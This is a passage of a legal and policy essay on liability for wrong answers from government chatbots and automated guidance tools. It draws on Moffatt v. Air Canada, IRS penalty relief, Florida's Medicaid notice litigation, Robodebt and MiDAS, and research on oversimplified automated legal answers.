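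The pensioner's case is weak, but the house-giver has a decent reply. A *relevant* qualification ought to address the point in question, and a notice that AI can make mistakes does not indicate that gifts of houses might be taxable. The same notice appears whether an answer is right or wrong. The government has also promoted the chatbot as a way to reduce calls. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes the government's claim that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. It would be unattractive for HMRC to argue that people were unreasonable to believe a chatbot it had sent them to.

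HMRC would probably still win today. The app tells users to check before they act and gives them the link, so it is hard to call enforcing the law an abuse of power. LITRG also tells readers that they remain responsible for following the tax rules, and advises them to take screenshots. Reader studies have examined whether people notice and follow such warnings.

### Company chatbots in Canada and Germany

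In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected an argument that a customer should have checked a chatbot's answer against the page it linked to. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page stating that the discount could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt booked two full-price flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

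The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care;
- the statement was untrue or misleading;
- Air Canada had been careless in making it;
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it;
- this reliance had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

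Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He seems to have made an error that cost Moffatt C$10, since the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 and he used C$1,630.36. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI, and that someone may have written a wrong or outdated script. Rivers relied on Air Canada's responsibility for its website, so the type of software probably would not have changed the result.

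A German appeal court also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The chatbot belonged to a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, and it allegedly told people, falsely, that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible, regardless of the data behind the chatbot, and banned the false claims. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court because the question was new.

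Under the reasoning in these cases, a public body would struggle to deny that its chatbot's words are its own. Westmark chose the software, put it on its own website and invited Ana to use it. But she would also need a legal right to sue, and neither case gives her one. In Moffatt, the duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer. The Hamm case concerned misleading commercial practices and ended in an injunction, with no compensation for anyone who had believed the chatbot.

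Someone suing a US federal agency could prove all five points that Moffatt proved and still lose, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims of misrepresentation. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but it doesn't remove the government's immunity. Lynch's *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services* uses Moffatt as a warning for New Zealand's planned GovGPT. The warning is fair about how such systems go wrong, but the case is a much weaker guide to whether the state would have to pay.

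English law gives people more scope to recover their losses, since they can sue public bodies for careless statements. They usually have to show that the body took on responsibility towards them, and a disclaimer can defeat that. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the case that established liability for careless statements, the bank was not liable because it had given its reference "without responsibility". Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that a general disclaimer should not always have this effect, since it would be odd for one to remove the duty of a person who gave detailed legal advice for a fee.

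Wong's argument is about commercial providers, however, whereas GOV.UK Chat is free and is designed not to give advice. A citizen might have more success relying on the legislation on unfair consumer notices, which defines a business to include government departments. A court could at least consider whether it is fair to offer an official answer and disclaim all of it.

German public law is more generous. The state can owe damages when an official carelessly gives someone wrong information. In social security cases, courts can also put claimants in the position they would have been in if the office had advised them properly, as long as the law allows that result. Courts developed these remedies for human officials, but the remedies are more promising for someone in Ana's position than the Hamm ruling.

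### Protection from tax penalties

Tax law offers more modest protection. A person who follows wrong official advice may escape the penalty for underpaying but still have to pay the tax. Suppose the advice leads someone to underpay by $5,000. The usual US penalty for negligence is 20% of the underpaid tax, or $1,000 here. Relief cancels the penalty, but the taxpayer still owes the $5,000, normally with interest.

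Section 6404(f) of the US Internal Revenue Code requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to cancel a penalty that results from its wrong written advice. The rule applies only if an IRS officer or employee gave the advice in an official capacity, in reply to a specific written request. The taxpayer must also have supplied adequate and accurate information and reasonably relied on the advice.

Automated answers do not fit these conditions well. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, a decision tree, gives written answers, but no employee has considered the person's facts, and it is doubtful that a series of clicks counts as a "written request". A typed question to a generative assistant looks more like a written request, but the reply is even less like an employee's advice. Blank and Osofsky report in *Automated Agencies* that the Interactive Tax Assistant's final screen mentions limits on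 relief under section 6404(f), but not whether its answers support any other defence.

In their example of another defence, a car salesperson asks the assistant whether the cost of a business degree is tax-deductible. After some yes-or-no questions, it replies that the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results. If it penalised the salesperson for negligence, he might argue that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction. But that defence requires a source from a fixed list, which includes statutes, regulations and court decisions but not the IRS's own assistant.

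He could also argue that he had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, a defence that depends on all the circumstances. In 2021 the IRS announced that people who reasonably relied in good faith on the frequently asked questions on its website would not face penalties to which this defence applies. It seems that people who rely in the same way on an automated answer from that website should get the same protection, especially since the assistant tailors its answers, which gives people more reason to trust them.

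In Britain, Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to overturn a fine, because the app shows repeated reminders to check its answers. Users may also struggle to prove what the chatbot told them. They can look back at their conversations for only 90 days, but HMRC normally has 12 months from receiving a tax return to open an enquiry, so someone who didn't take a screenshot might have nothing to show. The government keeps logs for 12 months, but separately from users' login identities. Years before the chatbot, Williamson (2018) pointed out in *Traps for the unwary* that people without an adviser have only the official guidance to rely on and can incur penalties by following it.

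### Should agencies stand by automated answers?

Blank and Osofsky think agencies should change this themselves. When a tool gives everyone the same statement, they think the agency should let people reasonably rely on it and should treat itself as bound by it. They would not extend this to answers that depend on what a user enters, because someone could describe a personal purchase as business equipment, be told it is deductible, and then try to hold the IRS to that answer.

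Blank and Osofsky would allow both sorts of answer as a defence against penalties. Courts and agencies could still reject the defence if the user had entered false information. Users would need a record of what they asked and what the tool replied. The Interactive Tax Assistant did not offer one until a federal advisory body recommended such records in 2022. Until agencies accept the proposals, Blank and Osofsky want a short, plain warning that people can't hold the agency to the tool's answers. Some officials they interviewed said people did not rely on the tools at all.

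Blank and Osofsky's proposal to bind agencies covers only statements that "do not conflict with formal law", meaning statutes, regulations and the like. It would help where the law is unsettled or the agency has a choice, because the agency could not switch to a harsher reading after someone had acted. It would not have helped Richmond, because the form he was given contradicted the statute. It also would not cover most generative assistants, because their answers vary with the user's wording. Penalty relief would cover those answers, so it is the more useful proposal as governments move to language models.

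In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Point-and-Click Government*, a review of Blank and Osofsky's book, Hickman supports agencies binding themselves to their guidance and sees penalty relief as the minimum. Lawyers have long known that informal guidance has limited reliability, but agencies design automated tools for ordinary people, who take the answers at face value. She calls officials who fail to see this "willfully blind".

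Kennedy objected in Richmond that if agencies had to stand by what they told people, they would cut back their information services or put every answer through strict controls, and people who couldn't afford private advice would lose most. The objection has some force for tax. In 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of calls, according to Blank and Osofsky, so someone who lost the online assistant might well have nobody to ask.

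But the objection is much stronger against paying out public money than against cancelling penalties. When the IRS cancels a penalty, it still collects all the tax the law requires and gives up only a punishment for doing what its own website suggested. The IRS has kept publishing frequently asked questions since its 2021 promise. Agencies would also still have a reason to keep their chatbots, because they save money when people use a chatbot instead of the telephone. Blank and Osofsky expect officials to take more care over answers that bind them, and some extra caution would be welcome. An agency that withdrew its flat answer on business degrees and explained that the law was unsettled would be giving better advice.

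Penalty relief would not help Ana, because her problem is a lost benefit, not a fine. If a chatbot's wrong answer made her miss a deadline, she would need a rule like the one Congress passed for Social Security in 1989, but extended to cover the agency's automated answers as well as its officers and employees. Westmark would then treat her as having applied on the day the chatbot misled her. It would pay her only what the law already provided, so the chatbot's answer would not change the conditions for the benefit.

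## Court and inquiry records: letters that misled people

Under a Florida rule much like the one that protects Ana, a woman who has Medicaid while pregnant keeps it until 12 months after the pregnancy ends, even if her income rises above the limit. In 2023 the state wrongly ended this coverage for at least three women, and none of the letters it sent them explained the rule. Two of the women, Chianne D. and Kimber Taylor, sued along with their children. Their case, *Chianne D. v. Harris*, became a class action over how Florida tells people that their income is too high for Medicaid.

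Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held the trial in summer 2024 and issued 273 pages of findings and conclusions on 6 January 2026. The system at issue is rule-based. Neither it nor the Australian and Michigan systems discussed later used a language model.

The dispute grew out of the pandemic, when Congress gave states extra Medicaid money on condition that they kept people enrolled. The condition ended in March 2023. Over the next 12 months, Florida's Department of Children and Families rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people.

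### How Florida makes a letter

When someone applies online, software copies the answers into the department's mainframe, which also receives data from outside sources. A caseworker checks the information and decides which income figures to use. Judge Howard found many opportunities for error at this stage. For example, one wage database shows gross pay, although Florida does not count pre-tax health insurance premiums as income. Until December 2023 the application form didn't ask about such deductions. A caseworker can also mistype a figure, or record two weeks' pay as one week's, which doubles the monthly income.

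The mainframe, called FLORIDA, dates from 1991. One module works out whose income counts towards a person's eligibility, and another compares that income with the limit. A caseworker then approves, denies or closes the benefit in an authorisation module.

If someone's income is over the Medicaid limit, the mainframe next checks whether they qualify for a program called Medically Needy. This program pays for care only in months when a person's medical bills reach a set amount, which in Chianne D.'s case was nearly her family's whole income. When the mainframe sets up the new coverage, it deletes the result of the Medicaid test, including the income limit it applied and reason code 241, "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program."

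The underlying income data survive, but at the time of the trial a caseworker had to re-enter code 241 by hand. An official who had worked at the department for 38 years wrongly testified that the system filled it in automatically, but the consultant in charge of maintaining the system explained that it did not. In August 2024, shortly after the trial, the department changed the software to keep the code.

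The department has about 576 reason codes for Medicaid, including 86 for telling people they are ineligible. Caseworkers can't edit the wording. They get little training in what the codes mean, have a target of roughly 400 to 600 cases a month, and don't see the letter before it goes out. Nobody regularly checks whether they chose the right code.

Some caseworkers therefore didn't use the income code when they ended coverage because of income. Code 249 produced the sentence "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program." Caseworkers used it for people they had moved from full Medicaid to Medically Needy, although several officials agreed that the two were not the same type of assistance. A staff memo in June 2023 told them to stop. Tonyaleah Veltkamp, a senior official, testified that the memo was inconsistent with her understanding and that the department allowed the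 practice.

The department reworded several codes in December 2023. The new wording of Code 374 gave the reason as "income and/or a change in your household circumstances". A lawyer asked Veltkamp how readers could tell which requirement they no longer met, and she replied, "They wouldn't be able to know." Lawsuits are a good source of this kind of evidence because lawyers can obtain internal memos and question under oath the people who run a system.

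Each night the mainframe sends the day's decisions to a separate notice system. Using templates from 2009, that system combines everything that concerns one payee, including food and cash assistance, into a single letter, apparently because the department thought one letter would be less confusing than several. But a family's letter can contain several sections headed "Medicaid" or "Medically Needy", each listing several relatives without indicating whose eligibility it covers.

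Chianne D.'s letter was eleven pages long and had eight sections on health coverage. One section listed her newborn son as ineligible for Medicaid, and another, five pages later, listed him as eligible. The section that ended her own coverage, on page eight, gave the sentence for code 249 as the only reason and cited a statute about cash assistance.

### Kimber Taylor's letter

Kimber Taylor worked in a group home for people with psychological and mental disabilities. On 8 May 2023, late in a high-risk pregnancy, she reported that she was starting unpaid leave and would earn nothing. She applied for cash assistance the same day, without knowing that the application would automatically trigger a new review of her Medicaid. She gave birth to her son, K.H., later that month.

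Taylor and K.H. should both have kept Medicaid for a year, whatever Taylor earned. But a recurring mainframe fault ended Taylor's pregnancy coverage early and made the system assess her as an ordinary parent. The software also failed to give K.H. the automatic coverage for newborns, for reasons nobody identified at trial. Both now faced income limits, and a caseworker disregarded Taylor's report of zero pay and used outside data that put them over those limits. Judge Howard found that both would have qualified despite the software errors if the caseworker had entered zero.

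The letter of 8 June began with a refusal of cash assistance. The next pages listed K.H. as enrolled in Medically Needy from July and Taylor as ineligible, with no reason given. Another section listed both as ineligible for Medically Needy in May and June because of "the same type of assistance from another program", presumably the Medicaid they already had.

Page five listed 30 June as the date their Medicaid would end. The stated reason was that Taylor or someone in her household would "remain eligible for Medicaid under a different Medicaid coverage group". This section didn't mention income, and nothing in the letter showed that the department had rejected her report of unpaid leave.

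Taylor could not tell whether she and her son were still covered. She phoned the department, and when she eventually got through, an agent said her income was too high but gave no figures. She could have asked for a hearing, but page eight warned that she would be "responsible to repay any benefits" if she lost. This was false for Medicaid, where people must repay only in cases such as fraud. Because of the warning, she decided not to appeal.

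She and K.H. lost full Medicaid in July. She tried the federal insurance marketplace and learned that she should qualify for Medicaid. Florida's insurance program for older children turned K.H. down because he was under one. A nurse then told her about the year of coverage after a birth, and lawyers from the Florida Health Justice Project took on her case. On 5 August the department restored Medicaid for both, backdated to 1 July.

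The false repayment warning was in the template for every Medicaid termination letter, so it may have discouraged many people from appealing. The department changed "will" to "may" in October 2023, after the plaintiffs sued, and corrected the paragraph in April 2024. But the old warning still appeared when people logged in to their online accounts, and a similar one was in the letter the department sent to people who had asked to keep their benefits during an appeal.

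### What the missing figures would have shown

Florida's letters left out the income the department had counted, the income limit, and the household size it had used. Taylor had reported earning nothing, so an income figure could have alerted her at once.

Seeing the household size would also have helped the family of A.V., a two-year-old plaintiff. The department counted six people when it should have counted eight, which lowered the monthly income limit from $6,110 to $4,868. It also used old wage data that put the family's income at about $6,457, although her parents had reported about $4,727. William Roberts, a Medicaid specialist at the department, couldn't work out from the letter, the online account or the website why the department had found A.V. ineligible. To find out, he needed an internal screen that families cannot see.

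Figures would have helped Chianne D. less; like Ana, she needed to see a line about pregnancy. She spoke to agents repeatedly over three days, and they eventually told her how much income they had counted and which of her husband's pay slips they had used. Nobody told her that, as a new mother who had been on Medicaid, she did not have to meet an income limit. She withdrew her request for a hearing about four months after giving birth, still unaware of the rule. The department discovered its error only through the lawsuit.

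### The call centre and the website

The state's witnesses described other places where people could find out why they had lost coverage, mainly a call centre. In April 2024, callers asked for an agent in about 1.38 million calls. The system disconnected more than half of those calls with a message that all lines were busy. Other callers gave up while on hold, and only 32% reached an agent.

Even then, the agent might not know the answer. Judge Howard found that about 313 agents in the state had the training to explain a Medicaid termination, and that callers with eligibility questions were likely to regularly receive wrong or confusing answers. In one recorded call, Lily Mezquita, who had lost her coverage while seven months pregnant, cited the department's website and the statute on continuous coverage. The agent, while consulting more experienced colleagues, insisted that this information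 was out of date.

The online account was no better as a substitute. It held copies of the letters and the person's own application, but not the income the department had counted or the Medicaid income limit. It did show an income limit for food and cash assistance, so the omission was avoidable.

The public website linked to a table of income limits written for staff. Its "Family Size" column referred to the number of people the department counts for a particular applicant, which can differ from the number in the family. A community health educator with a master's degree testified that he needed a few months and help from experienced colleagues and lawyers to learn to use the table and the policy manual. Until April 2024, the department's fact sheet also wrongly listed coverage after a pregnancy as lasting two months. Someone in Chianne D.'s position who found the official guidance could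 therefore have concluded that her letter was correct.

### The state's defence and the cost of better letters

At trial, Chianne D. acknowledged she had understood from her letter that her coverage was ending, on what date, that her income was supposedly too high, and that she could ask for a hearing. The State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) argued that due process requires reasonable notice and that what counts as reasonable is flexible. Her letter was arguably good enough if a letter only has to announce a decision and mention a hearing.

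The National Health Law Program (2026), which represented the plaintiffs, replied that under Goldberg and Mullane, a termination letter should let people correct errors or plan for the loss of coverage. This seems the better reading of those cases. Chianne D. understood the department's conclusion but had no way to discover that it was wrong.

The state also objected to spending heavily on changes to a mainframe it would soon retire. It was in the fourth year of a six-year project to replace the mainframe, for which the legislature had already set aside nearly $100 million, and it expected that new letters might be ready as early as 2027. At trial, officials had put the cost of the whole project at $183 million, with the federal government paying 90%. That amount was for replacing the department's benefits software, not for adding an income figure to a letter.

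While the larger project continued, the department had already reworded reason codes, corrected the appeal paragraph and stopped the mainframe from deleting code 241. It also still had the income data behind each decision. It was therefore hard to argue that better letters had to wait for a new mainframe. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*, later reported that the state needed only months to fix the notices once it was under a court order.

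Restoring people's coverage while the state sent new letters could have cost much more. The state estimated that covering everyone who had lost Medicaid over income and not regained it would cost $155 million a month. The federal government pays about 60% of Florida's Medicaid costs, so the state's share would be about $62 million a month. This was a serious cost, but the total depended on how long the state took to send proper letters.

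### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Howard ruled for the class. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), her injunction barred the department from ending class members' coverage until it gave them adequate notice. It also gave the department 60 days to send new letters to members who had lost Medicaid between 31 March 2023 and 6 January 2026 and had not regained it. They could then appeal and keep their coverage while they waited.

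On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend the injunction. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), this left Florida until 1 May to either send corrected letters to people without coverage or reinstate them. Three appeal judges heard the case in August, and one of them, Adalberto Jordan, said, "This is pretty bad," according to Sexton's *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters* (2026).

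On 4 November the court upheld the ruling and the injunction. Venkatasubban reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026) that before Florida ends people's Medicaid over income, it must now give them the figures it used. This requirement would have helped Taylor more than Chianne D.

### How many people lost coverage by mistake?

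The department's records showed that 497,918 people had lost Medicaid because of their income between March 2023 and March 2024 and had not regained it by the end of that period. That is roughly the size of the class, but many of these people probably did earn too much to qualify. They were still entitled to a proper explanation, and the injunction gave them new letters and a chance to appeal, but not permanent coverage.

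Nearly half of the 11,134 requests for Medicaid hearings made between April 2023 and May 2024 led to a change, which gives some indication of how often the decisions were wrong. The department changed something in 5,415 cases before the applicant withdrew, and hearing officers wholly or partly granted another 69.

That proportion can't simply be applied to half a million people. Those who appeal are more likely to have noticed something wrong, so the error rate among everyone else may be much lower. But a false warning deterred Taylor, who had an excellent case, from appealing. The requests also covered all kinds of Medicaid disputes, not just terminations over income. Only a review of randomly chosen cases could give a reliable error rate.

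One trial also cannot establish how common bad letters are in other states, since agencies with clear letters are less likely to face such a lawsuit. But Florida was not unique. Judge Howard accepted evidence that Oregon had concerns about its own letters. In November 2023, Oregon restored medical benefits to people it had found over its income or asset limits, and paused further closures until it could provide more information.

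### Robodebt: a question that trapped people who answered it correctly

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared its benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two differed, it sent people a letter asking them to check their income. If they did not enter their pay for each fortnight, software spread the annual figure evenly over the period and often calculated a debt they didn't owe.

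In an April 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the letters for not properly explaining the averaging. They also omitted the scheme's helpline number and did not mention that people could ask for more time or for help from a compliance officer. Some people never received a letter because the department had sent it to an old address, and the software could then use the averaged figure because they had not replied.

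Suppose Dan earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost his job and claimed benefits for the rest of it. The department shows him the tax office's figure and asks him to confirm it. The figure is correct, so he does. The software may then treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when he had no job. He needs to know how the department will use his answer, because truthfully confirming the figure could create a false debt.

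The department added the helpline number to its letters in early 2017. The Royal Commission that reported in 2023 heard that officials had deliberately left it out to steer people towards the online system. A helpline would have made it easier for people like Dan to discover the problem, but the scheme continued for almost three years after the number was added, and the averaging would have been unlawful however clear the letters were.

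### MiDAS: accusations without facts

Michigan's unemployment agency asked people to explain their intentions before telling them what it thought they had done. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, software that compared claimants' records with information from employers. For almost two years, the agency could use MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud without any official considering their cases.

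A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), at a stage of the lawsuit when it had to assume that the claimants' account was true. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The questions included whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why they had believed they were entitled to the money. The questionnaire did not give the facts behind the agency's suspicion.

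People had ten days to reply. The agency put many questionnaires in online accounts that claimants had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. If someone didn't answer in time, the software automatically determined that the person had committed fraud. The notice then accused them of having "intentionally misled" the agency or concealed information, again without identifying what they had supposedly misstated. The penalty could be four times the amount the agency said it had overpaid.

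Suppose Maria correctly reports that she earned nothing in a week in March. Her employer gives the agency a total for January to March, and the software spreads it across all 13 weeks, so it looks as if she hid her wages. The agency's questionnaire asks whether she lied, which gives her no idea what to send. If it had read, "Your employer's report suggests that you earned $300 in this week," she could have sent in her pay slips.

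The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made on its own and found that roughly 93% were wrong. That figure measures errors in the decisions, not the notices, but it means that most of those people would have had a good answer to the accusation if the agency had told them what it was.

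## Interviews with officials, and the ethics of simplified legal answers

Florida's officials had to explain their letters under oath, but officials who run automated guidance rarely face such questioning, because people misled by a general answer seldom have grounds to sue. In autumn 2021, Blank and Osofsky interviewed some of these officials for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. The Conference adopted 20 recommendations based on their 2022 report.

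Blank and Osofsky first looked at automated guidance across the federal government, then held ten interviews with officials at the IRS, the immigration service USCIS, the student aid office, and the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies adopt technology. None of the tools these officials ran wrote its own answers.

### The Interactive Tax Assistant and Emma

The Interactive Tax Assistant began in 2008 as a tool for IRS telephone staff. Until then, staff had looked up answers in printed publications, and callers with the same question could get conflicting replies. The tool gave staff a fixed series of questions to ask and an answer to read out. The IRS put a version on its website in 2010, which covered 55 topics by January 2021 and gets over 2.5 million visits in a normal year.

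This decision tree works well on simple matters. In April 2020, a single mother who clicked through the questions about filing dates would have learned that her deadline was now 15 July because of the pandemic.

USCIS launched its assistant Emma in 2015 and named it after Emma Lazarus, whose poem is on the base of the Statue of Liberty. Emma sorts typed questions in English or Spanish and often opens a web page alongside the stored answer. By 2020 it had answered more than 35 million inquiries, and USCIS reported a "success rate" of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish. Those figures seem to measure how often the software found an answer, not how often the answer was complete.

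Suppose a permanent resident of the United States wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative. She asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave for that long. The stored answer is that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status, which is true. But she may also hope to become a citizen, which normally requires five years of continuous residence. Under the regulations, an absence between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless she can prove otherwise.

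The web page that opens with the answer mentions this problem, but under a tab about trips of more than a year, which she has no reason to click. A lawyer would probably have asked whether she planned to apply for citizenship.

### What the officials said

The officials were very confident that their answers were accurate. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. On this view, the worst outcome was that a user got an approved answer on the wrong topic. Emma's answer about the eight-month trip would count as accurate by that standard.

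Lawsky's *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* suggests that officials have this confidence because the tools mostly cut existing guidance into pieces, and officials who trust the guidance also trust the pieces. But readers can take a different message from the pieces than from the whole, as Cauble found in a survey about a man called Oliver, who has breathing difficulties after a stroke. His doctor strongly recommends that he leave his city while wildfire smoke hangs over it, and he wonders whether he can deduct the cost of the trip as a medical expense.

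Of 176 people who read the relevant IRS publication, 77% concluded that Oliver could not. Of 174 others who worked through the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions, only 53% reached that conclusion. The publication rules out trips for "general improvement of health", even on a doctor's advice, whereas the tool raises that point only with people who have already answered yes to an earlier question. The law on Oliver's case is unsettled, so the survey doesn't show which group was right, but it does show that people can draw different conclusions from a tool and a publication that formally agree.

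Legal review varied more than the officials' confidence might suggest. New text generally needed clearance from a central office or the agency's lawyers. In some agencies, a small team drew on the same text as the website and call centre. Elsewhere, a larger team wrote material specifically for the tool and took it to the lawyers, which was slow. Blank and Osofsky could not always tell who was responsible for noticing changes in the law. One official said it was harder to catch guidance that had gradually become outdated than to respond to a new statute.

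Officials had some evidence for keeping answers short. In user tests, people asked follow-up questions that the previous answer had already covered. Users also complained about too much text. "People don't read and they don't want a lot of content," one official said.

The officials' views on reliance are harder to accept. Some said that people did not rely on the tools, because anyone taking a legal position would still have to fill in a form. But a person who reads that she can't claim something is unlikely to fill in the form. The IRS was also advertising the Interactive Tax Assistant on Twitter as a place to get answers to tax law questions. All the officials agreed that users had no legal right to rely on the tools, yet one acknowledged that the agency's tool had no general warning saying so.

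Agencies judged the tools by number of users, satisfaction surveys and how often the software replied "I don't know". Blank and Osofsky found no evaluation aimed at people with unusual circumstances. The interviews are good evidence that officials believed approved text can't be wrong, and the lack of such evaluation follows naturally from that belief.

The interviews and legal examples are much weaker evidence of how often the tools mislead people. Ten interviews can't represent the whole government, and Blank and Osofsky could not arrange any at agencies without well-developed tools. They did not interview users, so the study can't show whether people relied on the answers. Blank and Osofsky also chose their legal examples to illustrate a problem, and a random sample of questions might have produced far fewer errors. When Osofsky later said that the systems get answers wrong "a fair number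 of times", she was describing a pattern in such examples, not a measured rate.

The interviews are also five years old. In UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025), Osofsky said that some agencies had since improved their warnings and record-keeping.

### Simplexity and a set of artificial teeth

Blank and Osofsky use "simplexity" to mean presenting complex or unsettled law as if it were simple and clear. This differs from simplifying the law itself, which Congress could do by, for example, making all dental work deductible. Simplexity simplifies only the description of the law, so the omitted conditions still apply to the reader.

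Their example of artificial teeth shows how this works. Section 213 of the Internal Revenue Code lets people who itemise their deductions deduct medical expenses above 7.5% of their adjusted gross income. Cosmetic procedures don't count unless they correct a deformity caused by a congenital abnormality, an injury or a disfiguring disease. The statute defines a cosmetic procedure as one that aims to improve appearance and does not meaningfully help the body function or treat an illness. Dentures that let someone chew therefore qualify, as do implants after a car crash, but replacing healthy teeth for a better smile does not.

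A user of the Interactive Tax Assistant chose "artificial teeth" from a list and learned that the expense was deductible, without being asked why they needed the teeth.

Suppose an aspiring model with an adjusted gross income of $80,000 spends $16,000 on new teeth purely for appearance. The first $6,000 doesn't count, so the model deducts $10,000 and, at a tax rate of 22%, saves $2,200. If the IRS never audits the return, the model benefits from the wrong answer. If it does, the model owes the $2,200 with interest, and perhaps a 20% penalty of $440. The loss could be larger if the model would not have bought the teeth without the deduction. Cauble points out that the model might also suspect that the answer was not meant for cosmetic work and claim the deduction anyway.

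The tool also errs in the other direction on the same deduction. Wallace, in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government “Slop”*, recounts Blank and Osofsky's example of a chronically ill taxpayer who pays for an aide at home. The tool's answer is that household help is not a deductible medical expense. That is right for most people, but the statute also covers some long-term care for the chronically ill. If she has the same income as the model taxpayer and spends the same amount on qualifying care, the error costs her $2,200.

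She may never learn of the model's mistake, because the IRS has little reason to audit someone who failed to claim a deduction. If she discovers it after the deadline for correcting her return, the wrong answer probably won't get her more time. Cauble cites a court that refused an extension to a taxpayer whom an IRS agent had misinformed.

Simplexity can also enter through the questions a tool asks. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, the parents of a college swimmer want to know whether her scholarship is taxable. The tool asks how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. She must compete and may have to attend fundraising events, so they answer "All", and the tool responds that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the college would not cancel it when the student can't take part, for example because of injury.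 The tool never asks about that. The parents need to know some tax law to answer the question about "services", even though it looks like a question of fact.

Cauble, following a point by the tax scholar Lawrence Zelenak, found a different fault in the tool's answer on business degrees. The tool stated that the cost was deductible and only below that, as an afterthought, explained that employees could no longer deduct educational expenses. For an employee such as the car salesperson in Blank and Osofsky's example, that explanation reversed the answer.

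### Who bears the cost of a simple answer

A rich taxpayer who reads that household help is not deductible can ask an accountant to check, while someone without an adviser is more likely to accept the answer. In a 2021 IRS survey, people with lower incomes were also more likely to trust the agency to help them understand their obligations. The people who depend most on free tools are therefore often the least able to notice an error.

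Wrong answers in the user's favour also affect people unequally. Wealthier people can pay for a written legal opinion that may protect them from penalties. People on low incomes can face more audits. For 2017, the IRS audited 1% of returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, compared with 0.3% of other returns. Cauble also cites an estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for others.

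The medical examples illustrate this argument imperfectly, because few people on low incomes itemise their deductions. Ana's benefit illustrates it better. A scripted assistant that ignored pregnancy would still be right about most people over Westmark's income limit, but new mothers who are short of money would bear the losses.

*Administrative Burden* (2018), by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, helps explain those losses. It describes three kinds of costs people face when dealing with government: the learning costs of finding out what they can claim, the compliance costs of filling in forms and collecting documents, and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. These costs can stop eligible people from getting help, and they are hardest on those with the least money, education or good health to cope with them.

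A scripted assistant reduces the effort of learning the rules for someone with an ordinary case. It may increase that effort for Ana, because she now has to discover both that an exception exists and that an official answer left it out. She might then need to phone, find the rule and persuade a caseworker while caring for a seven-month-old baby.

Herd and Moynihan also argue that governments choose where burdens fall and can take on more of them. The Social Security Administration, for example, keeps records of people's earnings, so retirees don't have to prove every wage they received. Westmark could likewise record births and apply the pregnancy exception itself, so Ana would not need to learn the rule. This is a better remedy than a clearer chatbot wherever the state already has the facts. It would not help with artificial teeth, because the IRS doesn't know why anyone bought them.

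An unqualified tone adds to the problem, because a reader told only "deductible" won't learn that courts disagree or that the law depends on facts nobody asked about. Lawsky thinks the conversational format makes this worse, because readers know that a leaflet is written for everyone but may take a chatbot's reply as personal advice. She compares it to ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions and convinced some of them that it understood. People without advisers can then fall into what she calls "double ignorance", where they have no personal advice and don't know that they lack it.

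It can be hard to identify anyone responsible for a mistake. Outside companies often supply the software, and typically only two or three employees build and maintain a tool, according to UNC School of Law. Blank and Osofsky report in *Automating Federal Agencies* that agency lawyers were often unsure how the tools produced their guidance and did not always help develop or check it. The people in charge tended to have technical or management backgrounds and to believe the output was not "law".

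Such an arrangement could produce Emma's answer about the eight-month trip even if everyone did their own job properly, because no one is responsible for asking what the woman needed to know before she left. A lawyer approves a true sentence about permanent residence, the vendor's software correctly matches the question to that topic, and a manager sees that the user got an answer.

### The case for imperfect answers

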